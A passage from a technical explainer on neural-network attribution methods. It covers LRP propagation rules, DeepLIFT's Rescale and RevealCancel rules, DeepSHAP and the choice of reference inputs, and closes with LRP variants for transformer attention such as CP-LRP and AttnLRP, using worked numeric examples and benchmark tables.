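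They recommended the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 for showing negative evidence. On the digits, this setting made negative relevance 5% of the total, and it appeared in places such as the broken loop of an "8". With α = 3, it rose to 30% and appeared in seemingly random places. But α = 1 was more stable on GoogleNet, a much deeper network.

The total in the last row of the table is 3 because the alpha-beta rule does not always conserve relevance. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) lists this rule among those that guarantee conservation, but when β is above zero, it conserves relevance only at neurons with contributions of both signs. Both contributions to h₁ are positive, so with α = 2 the rule passes down twice the relevance of h₁, and there is no negative contribution to offset the excess.

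This probably explains why *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) found the rule unstable when β was nonzero and many inputs or weights were zero. With more zeros, a neuron's remaining contributions are more likely to all have the same sign. One fix is to use α = 1 and β = 0 only at neurons where this happens. The example map then becomes (1.67, −0.67), which adds up to 1 and gives x₂ negative relevance again.

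### The input layer

Pixels need a separate rule. The rules for hidden layers assume non-negative inputs, but pixel values can be negative after normalisation. Also, if black is coded as 0, a black pixel gets no relevance under any of the rules so far, even if the network relied on it being dark.

The rule for bounded pixels uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, l and u:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢw⁺ᵢⱼ − uᵢw⁻ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ (xₘwₘⱼ − lₘw⁺ₘⱼ − uₘw⁻ₘⱼ) · Rⱼ

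The numerator equals (xᵢ − lᵢ)w⁺ᵢⱼ + (xᵢ − uᵢ)w⁻ᵢⱼ, which is never negative. It measures how far the pixel is from the value that would excite the neuron least, which is black if the weight is positive and white if it is negative. A black pixel can therefore now receive relevance through its negative weights.

Suppose the inputs in the example range from 0 to 2. The unit h₃ has a weight of −1 from x₁, and x₁ is 1 below its maximum, so its contribution to h₃ counts as 1, while that of x₂ is 2. With the basic rule in the top layer, h₃ passes −0.67 to x₁ and −1.33 to x₂, and the whole map is (0.33, 0.67).

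For unbounded inputs, Samek and colleagues list the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values. The flat rule ignores the weights as well and gives every input of a neuron an equal share. This blurs the map in a convolutional layer, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch. In a fully connected layer, every input gets the same score, so the map can't distinguish between them. In the example, the flat rule would give (0.5, 0.5) at (1, 2), whatever rule is used in the layer above.

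### Combining rules by depth

Early work used one rule for the whole network. Later users chose the rule by layer, and Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, described the pattern that had become common:

- In the fully connected layers near the output, the epsilon rule with a small ε, or the basic rule.
- In the convolutional layers, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 or 2.
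- In the first layer, the flat rule or the rule for bounded pixels.

The basic rule is least noisy near the output, where few layers remain above it, and it keeps the evidence for and against a class separate. Lower layers use the rules that favour positive contributions, because the basic rule's noise would build up there. In the example, using the basic rule on top and z-plus below gives (1, 0). The positive relevance that x₂ receives through h₁ now cancels the negative relevance it receives through h₃.

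*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used such a mixture on tissue images, with the epsilon rule in the top layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. It set ε to 1, which is not small by the usual standard.

Sarpong and Commey assign the gamma rule to the upper layers of deep classifiers, while *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* calls it particularly suitable for the lower convolutions. The lower layers make more sense, because the noise is worst there.

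Kohlbrenner and colleagues also tested the mixed strategy. They measured what fraction of the positive relevance fell inside the box around the object, using the network VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs and the shallower CaffeNet on photographs from the Pascal VOC collection. First they covered up either the object or the background, and confirmed that both networks relied mainly on the object. Some of the results:

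| Method | Pascal VOC | ImageNet | ImageNet, objects filling up to a quarter of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed rules (α = 2, flat rule at the input) | 0.532 | 0.714 | 0.397 |
| Basic rule throughout | 0.480 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| Alpha-beta throughout, α = 1 | 0.403 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.470 | 0.710 | 0.312 |
| Same score for every pixel | 0.322 | 0.547 | 0.128 |

The basic rule did worse relative to the others on the deeper network, as expected from shattered gradients. Alpha-beta with α = 1 ranked last among the real methods on Pascal VOC, where a photograph often contains several kinds of object and the rule tends to highlight them all.

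The mixed rules clearly scored best on Pascal VOC and on small objects. But over all of ImageNet they beat guided backpropagation by at most 0.004, and the mixed version with α = 1 scored below it, at 0.690. So the paper's finding that mixing "clearly outperforms other methods consistently" depends on giving extra weight to small objects.

No theory determines exactly which combination of rules to use. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* describes this as the main weakness of the modified rules, because users must adjust several parameters or mix rules for each dataset. Montavon and colleagues advised users who find the default maps unsatisfactory to choose a quality measure and select the rules that score best on it. This is reasonable, but it replaces the problem of choosing rules with that of choosing a quality measure. Researchers still compare the rules case by case. For example,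 *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) ran the epsilon, z-plus, gamma and alpha-beta rules on one fixed network, so that any difference between the maps came from the rules alone.

### Pooling and batch normalisation

Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the rules above apply to it. For max-pooling, Samek and colleagues send all the relevance to the largest value in the window, as ordinary backpropagation does with the gradient. Montavon and colleagues instead divide the relevance in proportion to the activations in the window, so that it doesn't jump when a different neuron becomes the largest.

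Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's weighted sum using averages from training. Once training is over it is a fixed linear step: subtract a mean m, divide by a spread s, multiply by a learned scale g and add a learned shift c. If it directly follows a linear layer with weights w and bias b, the two steps amount to one linear layer with

w′ = (g/s) · w and b′ = (g/s) · (b − m) + c

Practitioners usually merge them this way after training and before running LRP, so that LRP only has to process linear layers, ReLUs and pooling.

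Merging the normalisation into the linear layer makes no difference under the basic rule, because the map is gradient times input either way. It matters under z-plus or gamma, which assume that the values passed between layers are not negative. The sums passing from the linear layer to the normalisation can be negative, because there is no ReLU between them. A negative g also turns positive contributions into negative ones, which the rules handle correctly only if the user merges first.

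### Coding the rules as a modified gradient

LRP needs little special code. Montavon and colleagues handle each layer in four steps, here for z-plus:

1. Copy the layer, set its negative weights and its biases to zero, and run the activations a forward through the copy to get z.
2. Divide the relevance from above by z to get s.
3. Run s backward through the copy, as if it were a gradient, to get c.
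4. Multiply a by c. The result is the relevance of the layer below.

The library's own routines do most of the computation, so the same code works for convolutional layers. The copy has no biases, so biases receive no relevance and the total relevance stays the same even if the original network has them. Bach and colleagues' original alpha-beta formula did give biases a share, so two programs can return different maps while using the same name for the rule.

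Ancona and colleagues implement the epsilon rule by changing only the derivative of the activation function f. During backpropagation, their code uses f(z)/z, with a small constant in the denominator, instead of the slope of f. Multiplying the resulting gradient by the input gives the epsilon-rule map. This takes a few lines of TensorFlow, but it does not cover the rules that change the weights.

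*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* shows how to include those. Write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a factor, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. For the gamma rule, the factors obey

cⱼ = Σₖ (wⱼₖ + γw⁺ⱼₖ) · (aₖ/pₖ) · cₖ

where pₖ is the weighted sum computed with the enlarged weights. This is the chain rule with different weights, and with the ratio aₖ/pₖ in place of the ReLU's slope. To make a library compute it, let each layer output pₖ · (aₖ/pₖ) and tell the library to treat the ratio as a constant. The forward pass gives the same values as before, and an ordinary gradient call returns the factors. In the example with γ = 1 they are 0.67 and 0.17, and multiplying by the inputs 1 and 2 gives (0.67, 0.33), as in the table. Attention layers, which multiply activations by each other, need further rules.

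### Common errors

**The map is full of "not a number" values.** This can happen even in the example when γ = 1. The enlarged contributions to h₂ are then 2 and −2, so its denominator is zero. Its relevance is also zero, so the computer divides zero by zero. Adding ε · sign(z) does not help if the library defines the sign of zero as zero, as many do. Bach and colleagues' original formula avoids this by treating zero as positive.

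**A few features can hold nearly all the relevance** when the epsilon rule is used in networks whose activation functions are nonzero at zero, such as sigmoid or softplus, as Ancona and colleagues observed. At z = 0.01 the sigmoid returns about 0.5, so f(z)/z is about 50, although the slope there is only 0.25. If a small change in ε greatly changes the map, this large ratio is the likely cause. ReLU and tanh avoid the problem because their outputs shrink along with z.

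Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that the alpha-beta rule can reverse the signs of the relevances when it is applied to a negative logit. At (1, 4) the example output is −1 and the basic rule gives (3, −4). Z-plus gives all the relevance of −1 to h₁, the only unit that raised the output, and the map is (−0.2, −0.8). The gamma rule can also produce very large values when the logit is negative. At (0.1, 2) the output is −1.7, and with γ = 1 the relevance of h₁ is −17.85. Using the basic rule in the top layer prevents both problems, because its denominator there is the logit.

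**The total drifts from layer to layer.** Some drift is normal with biases or a sizeable ε. Growth by a constant factor per layer suggests that β has the wrong sign. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1, so the rule written as α = 2, β = 1 with a minus sign before β becomes α = 2, β = −1 in their notation. With the wrong sign, a neuron with both positive and negative contributions passes down three times its relevance, a factor of 59,049 over ten layers. Many programs hide this error by rescaling a heatmap to run from −1 to 1 before showing it, so the totals have to be checked before rescaling.

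The formula for the "ε-stabilized rule" in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* keeps only positive contributions, so the rule is z-plus with a stabiliser, not the ε-rule its name suggests.

The equality with gradient times input is also a good test for new code. On a ReLU network, with a tiny ε and the biases in the denominators, the basic rule should produce the same map as the library's gradient multiplied by the input, up to rounding. Checking only the total would miss any mistake that sends the right amount of relevance to the wrong input.

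## Comparing with a reference input: DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

LRP's basic rule failed on the saturated network because the hidden unit was off and had no relevance to pass down. DeepLIFT avoids this problem by explaining how much the output changes from its value at a reference input, instead of explaining the total output. The user chooses the reference to represent the absence of a signal, and the method divides the change in output among the inputs. In the saturated network, the hidden unit is 1 at the reference (0, 0) and 0 at the input (1, 1), so DeepLIFT can trace the unit's change to the inputs.

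DeepLIFT has two versions. *Not Just a Black Box* introduced the first in 2016, and Shrikumar and colleagues added a rule called RevealCancel in the second, published in 2017.

### Multipliers

DeepLIFT runs the network forward twice, on the input and on the reference, and records every activation. Write Δ for the value at the input minus the value at the reference. Each feature xᵢ gets a contribution Cᵢ to the output y, and the contributions must add up to the change in the output:

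Σᵢ Cᵢ = Δy

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It corresponds to conservation in LRP, with Δy in place of y.

The backward pass carries multipliers. The multiplier from x to y is the contribution divided by the change in x:

m(x→y) = C / Δx

It resembles a derivative, but over a finite step. Multipliers also obey a chain rule. If x affects y through hidden units hⱼ, then

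m(x→y) = Σⱼ m(x→hⱼ) · m(hⱼ→y)

The backward pass therefore works like ordinary backpropagation, with a final step that multiplies each feature's multiplier by its Δx. The resulting feature contributions add up to Δy because the contributions to each hidden unit add up to Δhⱼ, and the contributions of the hidden units add up to Δy.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers weighted sums, where the multiplier is the weight. A bias has the same value in both forward passes, so it cancels and receives no contribution.

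The Rescale rule covers activation functions. If a unit's sum is z at the input and z⁰ at the reference, the multiplier is

(f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰)

When z and z⁰ are nearly equal, the code uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a tiny number. Unlike guided backpropagation, Rescale lets negative signals through, so its maps remain sensitive to the later layers.

In the saturated network, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is −1/−2 = ½. The weights on either side of the ReLU are both −1, so each input also has a multiplier of ½. The map is therefore (½, ½), whereas the gradient was (0, 0).

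Here are the Rescale multipliers for the main example at (1, 2), with two different references:

| Unit | z at the input | z at (0, 0) | Multiplier | z at (0, 2) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| h₂ | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The multipliers from the inputs to y are (3, −1) in both cases. The inputs differ from the reference (0, 0) by 1 and 2, so the map is (3, −2). With the reference (0, 2), only x₁ differs, so the map is (3, 0). The maps sum to 1 and 3 because the output is 0 at the first reference and −2 at the second. Neither map is wrong, but the second reference makes x₂ = 2 part of the background.

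The first map is again gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved that the two are always equal in a ReLU network with no biases and a zero reference, because z⁰ is then 0 at every unit and the Rescale ratio equals the slope. So Rescale can improve on gradient times input only if the network has biases or the reference is nonzero.

It also means that Rescale can keep the jumps in attribution that it was meant to remove. Shrikumar and colleagues show that it removes jumps caused by a bias, such as the one at x = 10 for ReLU(x − 10). But with a zero reference, Rescale's attributions for the example network still jump where x₁ equals x₂, as those from gradient times input do.

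### RevealCancel

Rescale also gives misleading answers when inputs cancel inside a unit. Shrikumar and colleagues use the smaller of two numbers as their example, which a network can compute as

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For the input (3, 2) and a zero reference, Rescale gives attributions of (0, 2), although setting either input to zero would make the output zero. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions, while RevealCancel gives (1, 1).

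It separates the changes that pushed the unit's sum up, Δz⁺, from those that pushed it down, Δz⁻. It then measures the effect of the upward push twice, once without the downward push and once with it, and takes the average:

Δf⁺ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

The formula for Δf⁻ is the same, but with Δz⁺ and Δz⁻ swapped. Δf⁺ and Δf⁻ are the Shapley values of a game whose two players are Δz⁺ and Δz⁻. DeepLIFT then divides Δf⁺ among the inputs that contributed to Δz⁺, in proportion to their contributions, and divides Δf⁻ in the same way among the inputs that contributed to Δz⁻.

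For the main example with the reference (0, 0):

| Unit | Δz⁺ | Δz⁻ | Δf⁺ | Δf⁻ | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| h₂ | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| h₃ | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Weighting the rows by 1, 1 and −2 gives (2.5, −1.5), the Shapley values from the first section.

The unit h₂ outputs 0 at both the reference and the input. If the next layer gave it a multiplier of zero, the total would still be correct, but the map would be (2, −1). Shrikumar and colleagues therefore pass on such a unit's positive and negative parts even when they cancel.

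RevealCancel removes the jump as well. It gives (4.98, −1.01) at (1.99, 2) and (5.02, −1.00) at (2.01, 2).

RevealCancel has a drawback when small fluctuations in a unit's inputs are only noise. If the unit is off for both the actual input and the reference, Rescale passes no credit back through it. RevealCancel may still pass some, because the positive changes alone would have switched the unit on.

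### Why the match with Shapley values can fail

The match with Shapley values in this example depends on the network's structure. In h₂ and h₃, each positive or negative contribution comes from a single input, so it doesn't have to be split between inputs. In h₁, both inputs contribute positively, but the ReLU is linear over the whole range, so their effects add. The output layer only sums the units, and Shapley values add in the same way.

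DeepLIFT can differ from the Shapley values even for a single unit with a bias. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (1, 2), with a zero reference, the output is 1. Both inputs are needed to produce it, so the Shapley values are (½, ½). Both DeepLIFT rules give (⅓, ⅔), because they divide the credit in proportion to how much each input changes the sum x₁ + x₂.

Depth adds another source of error. Suppose the example network has one more layer that applies a ReLU to y. At (1, 2) the output is still 1, and the maps are:

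| Method | Map |
|---|---|
| Rescale | (3, −2) |
| RevealCancel | (1.46, −0.46) |
| Exact Shapley values | (1.5, −0.5) |

RevealCancel is close but no longer exact, because it treats hidden units as players that can be present or absent independently. At the last ReLU, it includes the case where h₁ is 3 and h₃ is 0, which would make y equal to 3. No combination of present and absent inputs produces that case, because h₁ and h₃ depend on the same two inputs.

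### The original experiments

*Not Just a Black Box* tested the first version of DeepLIFT on simulated DNA. The network had to distinguish 200-letter sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG from those containing only one of them. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.907, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the published example, DeepLIFT gave both patterns high scores, while gradient times input missed GATA. The paper also compared maps for small photographs, but only by eye.

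Shrikumar and colleagues used a more demanding simulation in 2017. They inserted up to three copies of the binding patterns of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, into random sequences of 200 letters. A quarter of the sequences contained both patterns, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. One network learned three tasks: detecting GATA1, detecting TAL1 and detecting both together.

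Guided backpropagation times input gave TAL1 positive scores even when the task was to detect GATA1. The task that needed both patterns resembles taking the minimum of two numbers, because each pattern matters only if the other is present. On this task, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this. Using it in the convolutional layers too made the maps noisier, so the researchers preferred Rescale there.

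Shrikumar et al. also trained a network to 99.2% accuracy on handwritten digits. To turn an 8 into a 3, for instance, they ranked pixels by their score for "8" minus their score for "3" and erased up to 157 of them, a fifth of the image. They then measured how far the network's output shifted from 8 towards 3. Across 1,000 images, erasing the pixels selected by RevealCancel shifted the output more than erasing those selected by the other backward methods. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made the results worse.

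Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input on the digits, which suggests that saturation was rare in that network. So RevealCancel's advantage there probably came from handling cancellation rather than from comparing with a reference. The test also suited the method, because erasing a pixel meant setting it to black, the reference value. In the DNA test, the researchers knew which patterns they had inserted, but not whether the network relied on them in every sequence.

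### The relation to integrated gradients

Ancona and colleagues describe Rescale as a single-step approximation of integrated gradients. Rescale replaces the gradient at each nonlinearity with its average gradient, while integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. For a ReLU, the Rescale ratio is exactly the average slope between z⁰ and z.

With one hidden layer and a linear output, integrated gradients and Rescale agree. In deeper networks they can differ because, as Ancona and colleagues point out, the chain rule does not hold in general for average gradients. The example network with the extra ReLU on y shows this when the reference is (−1, 0). As the input moves along the line to (1, 2), y stays at −2 for the first quarter and then rises steadily to 1. The last ReLU is on only for the final quarter, so integrated gradients gives it an average slope of ¼. Rescale compares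 only the endpoints, between which y rises by 3 and the output by 1, so it uses ⅓. The maps are (1.5, −0.5) for integrated gradients and (1.83, −0.83) for Rescale. Because Rescale computes a ratio for each unit, two networks that compute the same function can get different Rescale maps.

Sarpong and Commey instead write that Rescale converges to integrated gradients for small input increments. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because both methods generally reduce to the gradient times the change in the input when the input is close to the reference, and useful references are rarely that close to the input.

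Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods agreed closely in tests on digits, photographs and film reviews, especially for simple models. The exception was a recurrent network for the reviews, which has gates that multiply activations. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (2, 3) with a zero reference, the output rises by 3, but their version of Rescale gives each input a score of 3, for a total of 6. *Not Just a Black Box* had already proposed a rule for products that keeps the sum correct. The multiplier for each factor is the average of the other factor's values at the input and the reference. In this example, the rule gives each input a score of 1.5.

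### Choosing a reference

To choose a reference, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The documentation for their code, Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, adds that a reference should scramble the properties the user cares about and keep the rest. It also recommends checking that the model's output on the reference makes sense.

A black reference works for images of handwritten digits because the background is black, but in colour photographs black can be part of the object. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) compares references for a photograph classifier. With an all-black reference, dark regions got low scores even where they looked important. Averaging over 1,000 random training images removed this bias. Kundaje Lab found that using a blurred copy of the image as the reference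 made the outlines of objects stand out, while a black reference gave more confusing maps.

For text, Sarpong and Commey list a paraphrase of the sentence as a possible reference. By the Kundaje Lab's principle, a paraphrase suits a question about wording, because it changes the words but keeps the meaning. A neutral sentence of the same length would be better for finding out which words made a review positive, since a paraphrase should be just as positive as the original. Setting every word's vector to zero is easier, but the result may be unlike any text the network was trained on.

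DNA models usually take four numbers per position, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results using the background frequency of each letter at every position as the reference, and from averaging over references made by shuffling the sequence. *Tutorial A3* of tangermeme, a library for analysing DNA models, uses shuffles that preserve the counts of neighbouring letter pairs. These shuffles keep the sequence's general composition but break up its binding patterns.

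A single shuffle is not enough, because any position where it has the same letter as the original scores zero by definition, even in the middle of a binding pattern. In the tutorial's comparison of 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 shuffles, the scores of two identical patterns became more similar as the number of shuffles rose, with diminishing gains. Comparing maps for two tasks requires using the same shuffles for both, or part of the difference will come from the references. According to the tutorial, nobody really knows which reference is best, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate one.

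The choice of reference can also change the question in a useful way. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) explains a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. With the general population as the reference, his age and sex dominated the map. With other older men as the reference, sex dropped out, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. A doctor would probably find the second comparison more helpful, because the man can change how much he exercises but not his age.

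### DeepSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined SHAP values as Shapley values in which v(S) is the model's expected output given the known features in S. Computing these exactly is impractical for most networks, so they proposed DeepSHAP, which adapts DeepLIFT to estimate them. Three assumptions separate its original form from true SHAP values:

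- **The features are independent.** The method can then fill in missing features without regard to the ones present. In real data this can create off-distribution inputs, such as an adult's height with a toddler's weight.
- **The model is linear.** The average output then equals the output at the average input, so one reference, the mean of the data, is enough.
- **Effects combine linearly across layers.** DeepSHAP computes Shapley values for small components, such as one activation function, and joins them with the chain rule for multipliers.

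Computing Shapley values for each component can still improve on DeepLIFT's hand-made rules. Lundberg and Lee give the example of three men who score 5, 4 and 0 and share a prize equal to the highest score, 5 dollars. DeepLIFT's 2016 rule for a maximum gives all of it to the first man. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars, because the second man would have won 4 dollars without the first. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit, their answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with DeepLIFT's rule. This supports Shapley values as a standard of fairness, but not as a description of how a network works.

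Chen and colleagues removed the second assumption. They proved in 2019 that Shapley values for a set of references, with features treated as independent, are the average of the values for each reference on its own. The correct procedure is therefore to make one map per reference and average the maps, instead of averaging the references first. Suppose the references for the main example are (2, 0) and (0, 2):

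| Calculation | Map |
|---|---|
| Rescale with the mean reference, (1, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Average of the two Rescale maps | (0.33, −0.33) |
| Exact Shapley values for the two references | (0.25, −0.25) |

The mean reference gives x₁ no credit, even though x₁ differs from its value in both actual references. Averaging the maps comes much closer. The remaining error comes from the third assumption, and using more references will not generally remove it. *Explaining a series of models* accepts this bias in return for speed. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes a less biased alternative, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, but it needs at least as many model evaluations as there are features.

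RevealCancel could reduce the error too. When Chen and colleagues explained the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100) at 100 random inputs, a modified RevealCancel came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel. But Kundaje Lab notes that three common tools offer only Rescale: DeepSHAP, Captum, and DeepExplain (by Ancona and colleagues). So a paper that reports DeepSHAP maps has probably used Rescale, averaged over references. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes a package that has both rules.

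### Checking an implementation

Summation-to-delta gives users a simple test. For each reference, the contributions should add up to the change in the output, apart from rounding error. A larger gap often means the software has treated a nonlinear layer as linear. Most tools keep a list of supported nonlinear operations and pass ordinary gradients through everything else without a warning.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows this with a network that predicts where a protein binds to DNA. A custom output layer was missing from the list, and the gaps ranged from about 0.7 to 1.4. After the user registered the layer's nonlinear step, they fell to around one ten-millionth.

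The test has to run before any averaging or correction. In the same guide, Captum reported gaps of 2 to 4 for maps that matched tangermeme's correct ones, because it had applied a correction for DNA letters before checking the sum. Passing the test shows only that the total is right. In the main example, Rescale gives (3, −2) and RevealCancel gives (2.5, −1.5), and both pass because each pair sums to 1.

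## Choosing rules for transformers and language models

The rules so far cover weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling. Language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, which also multiply activations by each other. Researchers have proposed rules for these products since 2022, but different rules give different maps.

### Attention, normalisation and gates

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. A map for text usually gives each token one score, which is the sum of the relevance assigned to the numbers in its embedding.

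Attention layers carry information between tokens. At each position, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The score zⱼᵢ is the dot product of the query at position j and the key at position i, divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores for position j into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

Aⱼᵢ = exp(zⱼᵢ) / Σₘ exp(zⱼₘ)

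Oⱼ = Σᵢ AⱼᵢVᵢ

An attention layer runs several of these units, called heads, in parallel. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. Many recent models use gated MLPs, which pass one weighted sum through SiLU and multiply the result by another weighted sum. Normalisation layers divide the activations by a measure of their overall size. RMSNorm, a common type, uses the root mean square.

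LRP's basic rule requires fixed weights, but the attention weight Aⱼᵢ changes with the input. Gradient times input counts every product twice, as Ancona and colleagues' version of Rescale did. For 3 · 4 = 12, it gives each factor a score of 12, so the scores add up to 24.

Softmax causes a different problem because its output is nonzero even when all its inputs are zero. For example, two scores of zero give weights of ½ each. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) compares this to a hidden bias, which absorbs relevance that then cannot reach the inputs.

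Gradient-times-input loses nearly all the relevance at normalisation layers. Doubling every activation barely changes RMSNorm's output, so the scores at that layer add up to almost zero.

Researchers largely agree on how to handle normalisation, activation functions and gates. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list the rules in a form that needs only small changes to the code. The forward pass stays the same, and the backward pass treats some quantities as constants:

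| Operation | Forward pass | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x divided by its root mean square | Hold the root mean square constant |
| GELU or SiLU | z times a gate between 0 and 1 | Hold the gate constant |
| Gated MLP | a · b | Halve the gradient of the product |

The relevance is the resulting gradient multiplied by the activations. The gate is the ratio f(z)/z from Ancona and colleagues' version of the epsilon rule. This ratio cannot grow very large here, although it could with the sigmoid. The basic, epsilon or gamma rule still applies to weighted sums.

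According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the MLPs, so older results may rest on incomplete rules.

### Constant attention or split attention

The main disagreement is about the attention weights. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) holds them constant, which makes attention an ordinary weighted sum of the values. This method is known as conservative propagation, or CP-LRP. Leaving out the small stabiliser ε, its rules are

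R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

R(Aⱼᵢ) = 0

where p counts the numbers within a value. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights:

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / 2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / 2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

It then carries the second half back through the softmax to the scores:

R(zⱼᵢ) = zⱼᵢ · (R(Aⱼᵢ) − Aⱼᵢ Σₘ R(Aⱼₘ))

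Finally, it divides the relevance of each score equally between the query and the key.

For the product 3 · 4 = 12, where 3 stands for the attention weight, CP-LRP assigns 0 to the 3 and 12 to the 4, while AttnLRP assigns 6 to each. The equal split is also the Shapley value with a zero reference, and DeepLIFT's rule for products gives the same result.

To illustrate the rules on a whole attention head, suppose the example network's two inputs, 1 and 2, are the values of two tokens with scores 1.10 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 2 = 1.25.

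| Rule | Value 1 | Value 2 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| AttnLRP | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.52 |

CP-LRP conserves relevance but does not show why the head weighted the first token three times as heavily as the second. AttnLRP includes some of that information. It gives the first score negative relevance because raising that score would shift weight from the larger value to the smaller one. But more than half of the relevance goes to the softmax's hidden bias. The second score is zero, so it gets no relevance under the softmax rule, which is gradient times input, even though raising it would raise the output.

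Achtibat and colleagues accept the loss of relevance at the softmax. They argue that a linear approximation of softmax should have a bias, and that most attempts to force exact conservation at this step can make the computation numerically unstable.

### The 2024 tests of AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on a vision transformer (ViT-B-16) and LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters by replacing parts of the input with a neutral value. They did this once starting from the most relevant part and once from the least relevant, and scored each method by the area between the two curves of the model's output, where higher is better. For Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, they used questions about a passage of text and checked how often the token ranked most relevant was part of the correct answer.

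| Method | ViT, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
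| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and the version in the table also uses gradients.

AttnLRP had the best score in every column, though it tied for first on Flan-T5. On the vision transformer, most of its lead over the original CP-LRP came from using the gamma rule in the weighted sums. The same change raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06, while passing relevance through the attention weights added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues saw strong noise in maps for vision transformers but no visible noise in those for language models, so they used the epsilon rule for language models.

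The largest gain was on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that uses a softmax to weight the outputs of several MLPs. Such a model has more products and softmaxes than a standard transformer, so the rules for these operations matter more.

The question test is weaker evidence than the replacement test because it assumes that the model relies only on the marked answer, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely accurate. The ranking also depends on the measure. When they compared the marked answer with all the tokens that had positive relevance on Mixtral, AttnLRP's overlap was 0.72, while AtMan, which suppresses tokens inside the attention layers, reached 0.83.

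### Comparison with leaving tokens out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) questions AttnLRP's product and softmax rules. Its standard is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the model's output when one feature is removed.

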